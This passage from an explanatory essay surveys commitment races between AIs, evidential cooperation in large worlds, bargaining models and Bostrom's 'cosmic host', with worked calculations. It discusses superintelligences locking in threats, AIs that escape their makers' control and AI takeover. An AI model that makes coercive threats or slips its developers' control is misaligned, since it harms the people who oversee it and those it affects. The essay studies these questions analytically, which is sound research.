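In the game of chicken above, a flexible Earth would get 3 against other flexible agents and 2 against those that had committed. It would avoid crashes on its own, because a crash needs two committed players. But it would have to give way to committed agents, and agents that predicted this would have more reason to commit. A local pact can therefore keep Earth from helping to cause a conflict, but getting distant agents to show the same restraint would require a universe-wide solution.

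### Whether numbers make it worse

In a large universe, Earth may have an enormous number of counterparties. If each has a 1 percent chance of having made a commitment incompatible with Earth's, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 counterparties clashes with Earth is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 counterparties, it is more than 99.99 percent.

However, the expected share of dealings that end in a clash is 1 percent whether there are a hundred counterparties or a billion. If Earth's civilisation cares about the total result of all its dealings, it loses about 1 percent of what it could have gained. Having more counterparties raises the total at stake but doesn't affect whether committing is better than staying flexible. In chicken, committing is better when fewer than half the others have committed, however many there are.

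The chances of clashing with each civilisation may not be independent. Earth might adopt a rule that almost all the others regard as bullying, and so clash with nearly all of them at once. If there is a 1 percent chance of this and no other risk, the chance of any clash is 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if the chances were independent, but Earth would lose almost everything in a clash. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so someone who fears a total loss should worry more about Earth adopting such a rule than about the number of counterparties.

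The number of counterparties matters if a single clash is ruinous. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a clash with any of 100 independent counterparties, Earth would need the chance of a clash with each to be below about 0.1 percent. This is a serious concern with civilisations that could reach Earth, but much less of one with those that never can, because they can harm only what Earth cares about in their own region. If a hundred civilisations each control a hundredth of what matters to Earth, a clash with one puts only about a hundredth at risk. The danger is greater if a hostile civilisation could create something so bad that it outweighed the good everywhere else.

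Having more parties also makes matters worse if all of them must accept the same compromise. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models three or more players who divide a prize over several rounds. Before each round, every player can announce the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement becomes binding with probability ρ and otherwise lapses. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division. If too few players accept it, the group tries again in the next round, when the prize is worth less to every player.

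When everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which every player makes the most aggressive demand that could still succeed, betting that all the others' announcements will lapse. They reach agreement in a given round only if at most one announcement becomes binding. With *n* players, and a probability ρ that each announcement becomes binding, the chance of this is (1 − ρ)ⁿ + *n*ρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹. The table shows the results if ρ is one half and each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by 5 percent.

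| Players | Chance of agreement in each round | Average number of rounds | Expected value of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 19% | 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 1% | 93 | 18% |

The players can avoid delay if they all make moderate demands, but this is an equilibrium only if announcements are likely enough to become binding. With three players, the probability that an announcement becomes binding, ρ, has to be at least √(2/5), or about 63 percent, and this threshold rises with the number of players. If announcements often lapse, a player is tempted to demand more and hope that someone else's announcement lapses.

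The delay disappears if the group can go ahead with one member missing. The proposer can then leave out whichever player demands the most, so the players compete to demand less. Miettinen and Vanberg find that any number of players will then agree at once.

Distant civilisations would rarely need everyone's consent. A group that agreed to respect each other's values could exclude holdouts by doing nothing for them, though it would need to predict who they were. The model also lets its players talk in rounds and see which announcements have become binding. It therefore shows that having many players can cause trouble, but not that it would do so among civilisations that have no contact.

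### Objections to the race

Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might make a commitment that could lead to a war, because it might commit before it was wise enough to know better. It would have a reason to commit early, since an early commitment can influence everyone who later learns about it. The post compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass it on. Both gain if they keep passing, but each does better by taking the pot just before the other would, so in the standard analysis the first player takes it immediately. Similarly, all agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner than the rest.

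This reply explains why an AI might commit too early, but not why its commitment would be so rigid. It could commit only to refusing threats and leave everything else open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that a civilisation lock in such a refusal before it simulates any alien superintelligence. But the AI would still need to decide what counts as a threat, and the two AIs in the fairness example went wrong there. It could allow exceptions for honest disagreements, but it would have to choose those exceptions early too. If it made an exception for anyone who would carry out a threat regardless, it would be giving in to those agents.

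Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so they may be rare among AIs. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt this:

- An AI could make a devastating lifelong commitment by altering its own code, which no human can do.
- Others could more easily verify that the commitment was real, especially if they could predict the AI in detail.
- Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are.
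- Reputation may restrain AIs less, partly because their threats could be so much worse.
- Humans do fight and threaten each other, especially where there is no government.

Reputation can also count against the argument. If many civilisations can predict how an AI responds to threats, it has a reputation with all of them, even if it has never dealt with any. Giving in to one would invite threats from the rest. An AI that cared only about consequences would then have a strong reason to refuse, so it might not give in as the argument requires.

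The post's third objection is that an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many similar bad arguments, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. It seems unlikely to be a reliable safeguard, since people who are very capable in most respects can still be pressured into a hasty deal.

An early commitment is not always a mistake. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share uncertainty about the future. The LessWrong post *Even if we lose, we win* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10 each, and a coin toss will decide which of them gets another $10. Each values money logarithmically, so an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. To each of them, the gamble is as good as having $14.14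 for certain. If they agree beforehand that the winner will pay the loser $5, both are certain to have $15. Once the coin has landed, the winner has no reason to make this deal.

The post suggests that AIs could make similar deals without any contact, even with AIs that might have existed if history had gone differently, by settling on a division that stands out to both sides as fair. An even split stands out for Alice and Bob because their positions are identical. Stastny and colleagues explain that every impartial rule recommends the same outcome in such cases, and that disagreements about fairness arise when the two sides differ. Two civilisations would probably differ a great deal in their histories and values. One reader of *Even if we lose, we win* replied that superintelligences might instead compete to exploit less sophisticated civilisations by winning commitment races.

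Some researchers are looking for a way to make clashes less damaging without first settling which rule is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concerns changes to how agents bargain that would leave them all better off.

### Whether anyone can bargain without contact

This argument assumes that agents can bargain with others they will never contact. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, another LessWrong post, questions this with the example of someone who leaves out an apple, hoping that a stranger will predict this and make a donation. If the stranger will donate anyway, the person has no reason to leave the apple, so the trade makes sense only if the stranger's prediction somehow depends on what the person actually does.

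Commitments face the same difficulty. Suppose it is worth *g* to you if a distant agent gives in, and carrying out a punishment costs you *c*. Let *y* be the chance that it gives in if you have committed to punishing a refusal, and *z* the chance that it gives in if you have not. Committing then changes your expected payoff by

*g*(*y* − *z*) − *c*(1 − *y*).

Let *g* and *c* both be 10. If the distant agent can predict you well, *y* might be 0.9 and *z* 0.1, and committing gains you 7. But if the agent knows only roughly how civilisations like yours behave, your own choice will hardly affect its prediction. With *y* at 0.52 and *z* at 0.50, committing loses you 4.6, because you often have to carry out a punishment that barely changed the agent's behaviour.

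The prediction will probably be poor, because the distant agent has never observed your civilisation and does not know that it exists. It could simulate a vast number of possible civilisations, and in a large enough universe some of the simulations would match real ones. But it would then find a vast number of possible demands, many of them in conflict. It could not satisfy them all and might reasonably ignore them. ECL requires less, because agents need to reason alike but not to predict one another individually.

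If detailed prediction is impossible, civilisations that can never meet gain nothing from these commitments, so they have no reason to race. Kokotajlo also thinks the problem matters most if acausal trade is real. But the war over two fairness rules doesn't depend on acausal trade, because the two AIs in that example eventually meet. AIs built on different planets could make commitments for many other reasons, such as deterring rivals at home, and discover that those commitments are incompatible only when their territories meet millions of years later.

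## The case that a large universe makes cooperation easier

Supporters of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) are more hopeful about cooperation between civilisations that will never meet. They claim that an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do, even if those agents never observe it (Chi and Aldred 2024, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*). A larger universe contains more such agents, which should make cooperation easier.

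The idea comes from *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017), which starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot talk to each other. Each can either cooperate, which gives each of the other 19 players $2, or defect and get $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. As in the game against a copy, a causal reasoner defects, while an evidential reasoner who believes that all the players think alike cooperates. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

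The players do not have to be copies of each other. If your cooperating raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by *r*, you can expect an extra 19 × $2 × *r*, which is more than $5 when *r* is above about 13 percentage points. With a thousand other players, *r* only has to be above 0.25 percentage points.

Oesterheld argues that civilisations in a large universe are in a similar position:

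1. Many agents elsewhere think about such problems in much the same way as we do.
2. They can still have different values, because a theory of rational choice tells agents how to pursue their goals but not which goals to have.
3. If we help other agents' values for this reason, that is evidence that agents who reason like us are doing the same.
4. Agents can often do a lot for someone else's values at little cost to their own, so all of them gain.

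For example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering may live in a world with hardly any left, where it could easily create art and science. Another agent may care only about art and live in a world full of art and misery. Each has done most of what it can for its own values, so each would gain more from the other's help than from its own further efforts. But they gain from this exchange only if they care about what happens in places they will never see.

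### Help that nobody repays

The agent you help doesn't have to be the one that helps you. In another of Oesterheld's games, the players stand in a long line and don't know their positions. Each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. The next player can't repay you, but if the player before you reasons as you do, your giving is evidence that you will receive $5.

Cooperation can fail if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody behind it, so it keeps the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, and so on down the line. The players could prevent this by committing to give before they learn their positions, or by being updateless.

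Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a powerful civilisation that discovers a weaker one and could destroy it for its resources. The weaker civilisation has nothing to offer, but the powerful one doesn't know whether a stronger civilisation will one day find it, and its own decision to spare the weaker one is evidence that stronger civilisations do the same. ECL could therefore also matter to civilisations that do meet.

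Agents in this scheme don't have to inspect one another. An agent that only pretends to help gets evidence that similar agents are pretending too. It can safely leave out agents that don't cooperate on this basis, since its own choice is no evidence about theirs. But if it looks for excuses to leave out more, it should expect others to do the same to it.

### When weak correlations add up

Most distant agents probably resemble us only slightly. Oesterheld argues that even a slight correlation with each can be enough reason to cooperate, because there are so many of them.

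Suppose cooperating costs you *c*, raises each of *N* agents' chance of cooperating by *r*, and each cooperative act is worth *b* to you. You should cooperate when

*rNb* > *c*.

If *N* is 1,000,000 and *r* is 0.0001, your cooperation comes with an average of 100 extra cooperative acts. If *b* is 0.1*c*, those acts are worth 10*c* in total, ten times what you give up. Cooperation would still be worthwhile at any *r* above one in 100,000, or above one in 10 million if there were 100 million agents. Agents that never cooperate don't change this result, however many there are.

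*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, a companion piece to Chi and Aldred's introduction, responds to the objection that this is a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward. It argues that different agents' chances of following your choice are probably at least partly independent. If a million agents each had a fully independent one in 10,000 chance, you could be almost certain of dozens of extra cooperative acts. It would be a long shot only if there were a one in 10,000 chance that all million followed your choice and otherwise none did.

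The formula also assumes that *b* stays the same as *N* grows, which is not always true. In Oesterheld's calculation, each agent can produce *u* for itself or *v* for each of *k* others chosen at random. If their choices are perfectly correlated, agents do better by cooperating when *kv* is greater than *u*. The total number of agents doesn't affect this condition, because a larger universe has more agents giving help but also more agents to receive it.

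A large universe therefore helps most if one act can serve everyone who shares a value, wherever they are. Reducing suffering in one place serves every agent who wants less suffering anywhere, but making one agent richer does not serve the others who want money for themselves. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, uses the term "universe-wide values" for values that would give most weight to distant effects if those effects were large enough.

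### Agents who already share your values

The most important thing *rNb* > *c* leaves out is that some of the correlated agents share your values. If you cooperate, they are more likely to spend their resources on someone else's values instead of directly on yours, and you lose *c* each time one does.

Let *M* be the number of agents who share your values, and *s* the amount by which your cooperating raises each one's chance of doing so. If *N* now counts only agents with other values, you should cooperate when

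*rNb* > *c*(1 + *sM*).

In the example, the left side is 10*c*. If *s* is also 0.0001, cooperation is worthwhile only when *M* is below 90,000. If 100,000 agents share your values, you gain 10*c* by cooperating but lose 11*c*.

This weakens the argument from size, because a universe twice as large would contain twice as many agents of both kinds. Once the numbers are large, what you give up yourself hardly matters, and cooperation is worthwhile if *rN* is more than *c*/*b* times *sM*. In the example, agents with other values would have to outnumber those with yours by more than ten to one, however large the universe is. Oesterheld's calculation avoids the problem by assuming that no two agents' goals overlap.

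The required ratio is higher still if we are more closely correlated with agents who share our values, as DiGiovanni (2025) suggests in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. If *s* were ten times *r*, the limit on *M* in the example would fall from 90,000 to 9,000.

### Bargaining without knowing the other side

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, puts these agents in a bargaining model. Each agent knows its own "type", meaning its values and situation, but has only beliefs about how common the other types are. Treutlein assumes that the agents' contributions to each type's values add up. This assumption suits someone who cares about total happiness in the universe, but not someone who cares about the average.

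A type of agent benefits from compromise if the help it expects from other types outweighs what it loses when its own members compromise. Both amounts depend on how common each type is. If an agent is certain that everyone whose decisions correlate with its own also shares its values, it has nobody to trade with.

One of Treutlein's examples has two types of agent, and each agent divides its resources between the two types' values. Returns diminish, so the benefit a type gets from an agent is the square root of what that agent spends on the type's values. The table shows the best even-handed compromise when each type believes that a given share of the other agents belongs to the opposite type.

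| Share believed to be of the opposite type | Resources each agent gives to the other values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain falls much faster than the share, because agents expect fewer partners and each partner also gives less. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly when returns diminish more steeply, as with logarithmic values.

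### Choosing one compromise

Real cases are less symmetrical, so the agents need a rule for dividing the gains. Treutlein shows that to take every chance to make everyone better off, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values, so they have to agree on the weights.

Giving every agent's utility a weight of one doesn't ensure that they have equal influence on the sum, because units of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change its own choices, but gives it a hundred times more influence on the sum. Oesterheld considers scaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, but objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. For example, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms would spend half their fortune on the beggar's goals and get little back.

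Oesterheld thinks it is more promising to scale utilities so that they all vary by the same amount. Treutlein objects that this too can leave agents worse off, and prefers the Nash bargaining solution described earlier. That solution has a plausible justification, so agents who cannot talk to each other might all settle on it.

The theory of rational choice doesn't determine which compromise the agents should choose. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best for it, given what that action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, but so can any outcome that all the agents prefer to the one where each serves only itself. The agents may therefore have a vast number of compromises to choose from.

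Treutlein calls an agreement stable if no group of agents could all do better by leaving it and cooperating among themselves. The Nash solution is sometimes unstable, and there may be no stable agreement. Suppose there are three civilisations, and each can help one of the others. When one helps another, the recipient gains 4, the helper loses 1 and the third civilisation loses 4. If two of them help each other, each gains 3 overall and the third loses 8.

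Each act of help lowers the total by 1, so the three payoffs can never add up to more than 0. Suppose that whenever some civilisations leave an agreement, the rest go back to serving only themselves. A civilisation that gets less than 0 will then leave, so an agreement can last only if all three get exactly 0. But any two could leave and get 3 each. Treutlein proves that a stable agreement always exists if those who leave expect the worst efficient response from the rest. So in the three-way example, civilisations stay in the agreement because they fear how the others would react if they left.

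### Goods that many value systems share

Agents have less to bargain over if they all value some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so if they choose independently, they all choose simulations. If they all chose the shared good instead, each would give up one galaxy of simulations for a million galaxies of the shared good, and be a thousand times better off.

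On Earth, each person in such a deal would rather let the others contribute, and Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design a voluntary contract that prevents this. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) removes the temptation, because someone who holds back gets evidence that correlated agents elsewhere are holding back too. Even a dictator who controlled all of Earth's resources would have a reason to contribute.

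Agents who share all your values still matter here, but they are less of a problem, since they too produce something you want when they cooperate. Forethought compares the number of correlated agents who share the common values with the number who share your private ones. In the example, the first group would have to be more than a thousand times as large as the second. The essay gives no agreed estimate of how large this ratio is likely to be, because its writers disagree about how closely an agent's private values correlate with its way of making decisions.

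Forethought also warns that many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does. Such people would not give more even if distant agents matched their spending. The shared goal could also be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, expects distant civilisations to share norms as well as goods, which he calls "acausal normalcy". A civilisation could reason about which norms almost anyone would accept, instead of simulating alien civilisations one by one and making a deal with each. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. The same norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

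Such a norm is easier to guess than the exact weights in a compromise. But Critch doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey it, and doesn't think it would solve the problem of making AI safe.

### Whether ECL would slow the race

Suppose one developer on Earth accepts ECL and its rival doesn't. If both have universe-wide values, and those values are equally common among correlated agents, Oesterheld's argument implies that the first developer should count the rival's payoff as much as its own. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, if the rival waits, the combined payoff is 6 for waiting and 5 for hurrying. If the rival hurries, it is 5 for waiting and 4 for hurrying, so the developer should wait in either case.

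The rival still does better by hurrying, so the developer that waits gets 1 and the rival gets 4. If the game is repeated, Oesterheld thinks the developer might have to punish the rival to some extent, since an unconditional promise to wait would give the rival no reason to stop hurrying. The case for waiting while the rival hurries also fails if losing to a reckless rival would be worse overall than a race between the two.

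Finnveden doubts that this reasoning applies to the current race, because competition between AI companies or between the United States and China doesn't look like a conflict between universe-wide values. Distant civilisations have no obvious reason to care about one company's profits or one country's security, so ECL gives a developer no reason to protect its rival's.

ECL could make a disaster on Earth seem slightly less bad. If humanity died out without leaving an AI behind, aliens might settle some of the space that humans would have used. Finnveden roughly estimates that a third of that space is beyond the aliens' reach, and that there is a one in three chance that intelligent life would not evolve again on Earth. On these estimates, about a tenth of the space would stay empty. Someone who cared about alien values as much as human ones would then see preventing extinction as about a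 tenth as important as before. Finnveden thinks ECL would give alien values at most half the weight of ours, so the reduction would probably be less than half. He expects a similarly small effect on the importance of preventing an AI takeover.

There is a better argument for restraint if avoiding disaster is a shared good, as Forethought suggests it might be. A developer that cares what happens on other planets could treat its own restraint as evidence that similar developers elsewhere are holding back, and it would gain from every disaster they avoided. It would lose nothing when agents with its own values held back too, so the simple condition *rNb* > *c* would apply again. But *c* might now be as large as losing a company or a war. Few developers are likely to care enough about distant planets to accept such a loss, and those that do probably already have strong reasons to be careful.

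ECL also gives developers a reason not to make exceptions for themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who wants everyone to cooperate except people named Dennis. The other players have no reason to adopt that rule, but they may well adopt similar ones that favour themselves. A developer is in much the same position if it thinks that everyone except the most careful company should stop, and that it is the most careful company. If correlated developers elsewhere reason this way, many of them will race, including some that are wrong about how careful they are.

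Most of the proposed implications concern what people and AIs do after the race. Finnveden would leave most decisions about ECL to a wiser future civilisation. In the meantime, he suggests making AIs, including any that turn out not to share human values, more inclined to seek deals that benefit both sides. He estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to improve how AIs without human values treat alien civilisations. Oesterheld wants future AIs to reason correctly about decision theory so that they can work out a compromise. He adds that developers would still need to give them good values, because an AI's original values affect the compromise it reaches. This gives developers a reason to slow down if rushing would make mistakes on these points more likely.

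### Whether commitment races come back

A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* says that commitment races don't seem to make much sense if one considers only evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In ECL, an agent's commitment is evidence that similar agents are making commitments of their own, rather than a way to make others give way.

In the earlier game of chicken, suppose the chance that the other player does the same as you is *q*, whichever you choose. Committing is then worth 4 − 3*q* and staying flexible is worth 2 + *q*. Staying flexible is better whenever *q* is above one half, so even a slight correlation is enough. A stronger correlation is needed if commitments are rare. If a flexible player faces only a 10 percent chance that the other has committed, staying flexible is better only if a player who commits faces a chance above 37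 percent. Finnveden suggests that spreading knowledge of ECL might discourage premature commitments, since they risk making everyone worse off for the sake of a better bargaining position.

The need for a single compromise brings back part of the problem. Oesterheld admits that if you accept a rule because it favours you, your choice is weak evidence that agents who know the rule would hurt them will accept it too. Agents' choices are most strongly correlated when nobody knows whom a rule favours, so agents have a reason to choose a rule before they find out.

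Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents who will share control of a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send some cake to itself or 20 percent more to the other. They can choose a rule before they know which flavour the machine makes. The table assumes that each can send itself one cake, that both flavours are equally likely, and that a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other.

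| Rule | Average for each agent beforehand | Strawberry lover, if the cake is vanilla | Vanilla lover, if the cake is vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Both send cake to whoever likes it more | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

Before they know which flavour the machine makes, both prefer the last rule. Once it turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing under that rule and would prefer either of the others. Oesterheld therefore recommends that agents become updateless before they learn anything that could change the weights they would choose. Kokotajlo described a similar pressure to commit before learning more. Oesterheld thinks that no civilisation will learn enough about the whole universe to shift the weights much, which would weaken this pressure. Finnveden suggests that it might be wise to keep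 early AIs from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

Disagreement about weights does less harm here than the clash between two fairness rules described earlier, as long as nobody punishes those who choose different weights. In Treutlein's example with equally common types, each agent should give half its resources to the other type's values. If one type gives half and the other only a fifth, the first still ends up 15 percent better off than without cooperation, and the second 60 percent. Threats could make the outcome worse. Treutlein thinks they should play no role in ECL because nobody makes them explicitly, but concedes that they might matter for the same reason that bargaining does.

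Some supporters of ECL hope to avoid choosing among detailed plans by making one broad commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with through ECL. They think this commitment would occur naturally to many different agents in similar enough positions to make it. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* finds this claim plausible but unconvincing, and thinks much of ECL's relevance depends on it. The commitment also doesn't settle how to weight the values, which agents can combine in many ways.

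## The case that an order among civilisations already exists

Bostrom thinks older civilisations may well have already established an order with agreed rules. If so, the universe-wide problem is already solved, and Earth would not have to work out a compromise with distant civilisations. The local task would be to build a superintelligence that fits into the existing order.

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever is responsible for this order, meaning the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale, across every universe that may exist. Its members could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in.

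### Why there may be a host

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several separate ways for one to exist:

- The universe may be infinite, very large, or one of many, in which case advanced civilisations probably exist somewhere.
- We may live in a computer simulation. If advanced civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of people like us, most people with experiences like ours are inside one.
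- A god or gods would qualify.
- Superintelligences built on Earth could become a host later, even if there is nobody else.

Several modest chances can combine into a large one. If someone gave the first three independent chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent, the chance that at least one is true would be 64 percent. But that is not the chance that one particular set of rules applies, because the hosts would be very different. A simulator could change our world or switch it off, while a civilisation beyond the horizon could only make predictions about us.

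The estimate for simulations also depends on disputed physics. In Bostrom's example, a quantum coin toss decides whether a civilisation that runs vast numbers of simulations ever arises. If only one result happens, there is about a 50 percent chance that we live in a simulation. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen in separate branches, so the simulations certainly exist. If the branch with simulations has 1,000 simulated people for each real one, and the two branches count equally, simulated people outweigh real ones by 500 to 1. The expected number of simulated people is the same either way, so Bostrom doubts that the difference matters to someone who judges outcomes impartially.

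### Why a newcomer might comply

The host's members could be united, indifferent to each other or at war. Bostrom describes two ways they might come to share norms. They might end up wanting the same things, for example because societies with AI advisers and the means to redesign themselves tend towards similar values. AIs that escape their makers' control might also mostly end up with similar unintended values. Alternatively, members with different values could coordinate after meeting or by modelling each other's choices. Even enemies can favour a common rule, as when two countries at war both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) adds that a civilisation might dislike the disapproval of others.

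A newcomer would have a prudential reason to comply if the host could affect it or anything it cares about. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* compares this to the position of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker should pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because those wishes will influence how the junior manager behaves.

Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons. The host's norms might be part of what morality is. If moral truth is independent of anyone's wishes, the host probably knows more about it than we do. We might also owe the host the same deference we owe other people in everyday life. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to shut it may still have a moral reason to leave it open. This comparison is weaker for civilisations beyond the horizon, because they are not in the compartment, and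 it applies to them only if they care about what happens here.

A superintelligence that respected the host's norms would be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen. It could use some resources for its own purposes but would not insist on its own view of how much influence each civilisation should have. The existing order might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each unit of energy, or more votes to those who arrived first. If the superintelligence accepted the rule already in force, it would avoid the clash between two fairness rules described earlier.

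Deferring is a good policy if there is an order to join. If there isn't, an AI that defers is like the flexible player in chicken, who gives way to anyone who has made a commitment. It might also mistake a bully's demands for a host's norms.

### Why the host might dislike a long delay

The host may have little influence over Earth today, because people don't know its norms and have almost no power beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region, so Bostrom concludes that the host may want us to build one. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would pose little risk to it, since the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer that, but a quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than none.

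A delay of a century probably matters little in itself on an astronomical timescale. Bostrom is more concerned that a delay could reduce the chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence. New weapons might destroy civilisation first, or a regime might make its ideology permanent by using AI for censorship and lie detection.

Some delays are riskier than others by this standard. Bostrom compares two pauses of six months:

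- **A developer's pause.** One developer is about a year ahead of its rivals when it works out how to build superintelligence. It chooses to wait while it double-checks its safety measures.
- **A global moratorium.** Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, campaigners persuade world leaders to stop everyone from running advanced AI models.

The developer's pause is limited because competitors will eventually catch up. A six-month moratorium could become permanent, because public opposition to AI may harden and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain power while it is in force. Bostrom therefore thinks the moratorium is more likely than the developer's pause to prevent superintelligence forever.

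This conflicts with the case for a binding treaty. The inspectors, penalties and worldwide coverage that would make a treaty hold would also make it harder to end. The developer's pause ends safely only if a rival is willing to go ahead, and such rivals are the reason developers cut corners. The pause also requires a long lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Even by the host's standard, a treaty might be worth the risk. Let *b* be the chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence, and *g* the chance that it is then a good citizen. A host that only wants to gain a good citizen should maximise *bg*. Suppose that without a treaty *b* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.5, which makes *bg* 0.475. A treaty that raised *g* to 0.8 would be better as long as *b* stayed above about 0.59. If a bad citizen would harm the host as much as a good one would help it, the host should instead maximise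 *b*(2*g* − 1). This is zero without the treaty and positive with it, as long as there is still any chance that someone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom accepts that the host may want people to work out how to align AI with human values first, provided this doesn't make permanent failure much more likely. But he is very unsure how delay would affect the kind of superintelligence we build, or which kind the host would prefer. Human values may be fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. If AIs that escape control tend to want as much as they can get, the host has reason to hope that alignment succeeds. But if such AIs nearly all share one goal and make up most of the host, they might welcome another AI of their kind.

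### The same worry without a host

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a similar view of pauses without relying on a host, which it sets aside with other "arcane" considerations. It considers only people alive today, many of whom will die of disease or old age unless superintelligence transforms medicine. Under many of the assumptions it tests, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

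Bostrom still prefers a pause by the leading developer to a government moratorium, but acknowledges that current leads are only a few months. He also considers an international prohibition, which, with effective inspection, could avoid some dangers of a national ban, such as AI work shifting to the military. But it would be more likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. He compares the danger to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because an international body with broad control over timing could keep finding reasons to wait.

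Bostrom thinks a more limited agreement could have a role. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, neither could easily pause alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such an agreement would answer part of the objection to treaties, although governments could still extend it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied, in a comment on the paper's LessWrong version, that its focus on existing people does not reflect the moral view he would endorse all things considered.

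### Five assumptions and three routes

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) is the sequel to a LessWrong critique of the cosmic host. The critique arranges Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder, in which each depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations and AIs are rational in roughly the sense that we understand.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
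3. They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
4. Some of these preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each of the five claims had a 70 percent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true would be 17 percent.

There are reasons to doubt several of them. Human reasoning may be an accident of evolution. Octopuses are intelligent and handle objects skilfully, but they have not developed anything like our technology. Many advanced civilisations may also not want to influence places they don't control. They might hide for fear of attack, refuse to interfere on principle, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If such civilisations greatly outnumber the host's members, the host has a weaker claim to represent civilisations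 in general.

The critique then describes three ways that norms might form, each of which could fail.

| Route | How norms would form | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Civilisations that meet work out rules through repeated dealings | One side can simply give orders, or neither can make believable promises |
| Influence | Strong civilisations shape what happens in regions they don't rule, because this is cheaper than conquest | Conquest is cheaper, or commitments aren't believable over such distances |
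| Correlated choice | Civilisations that reason alike adopt the same policies without contact | They reason too differently for one's choice to indicate another's |

Light-speed delays make contact and influence less promising, because two civilisations might in effect deal with each other only once. The three routes would probably also lead to different norms. For example, a border agreement might cover only what neighbours could check at the border. Even if all three routes worked, Earth might face a patchwork of rules with no single order to join.

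The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect each other to follow it. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, newcomers have a self-interested reason to obey but a much weaker moral one.

A simulator would not need any of these routes, because it could enforce its wishes directly. But Bostrom points out that it might have reasons not to interfere, so the lack of visible instructions is only weak evidence against its existence.

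### Norms that nobody can observe

Even if the host exists, people cannot observe its norms, so it is hard to see how the norms could guide them. A developer who wanted to obey the host could not tell whether to hurry, wait or stop.

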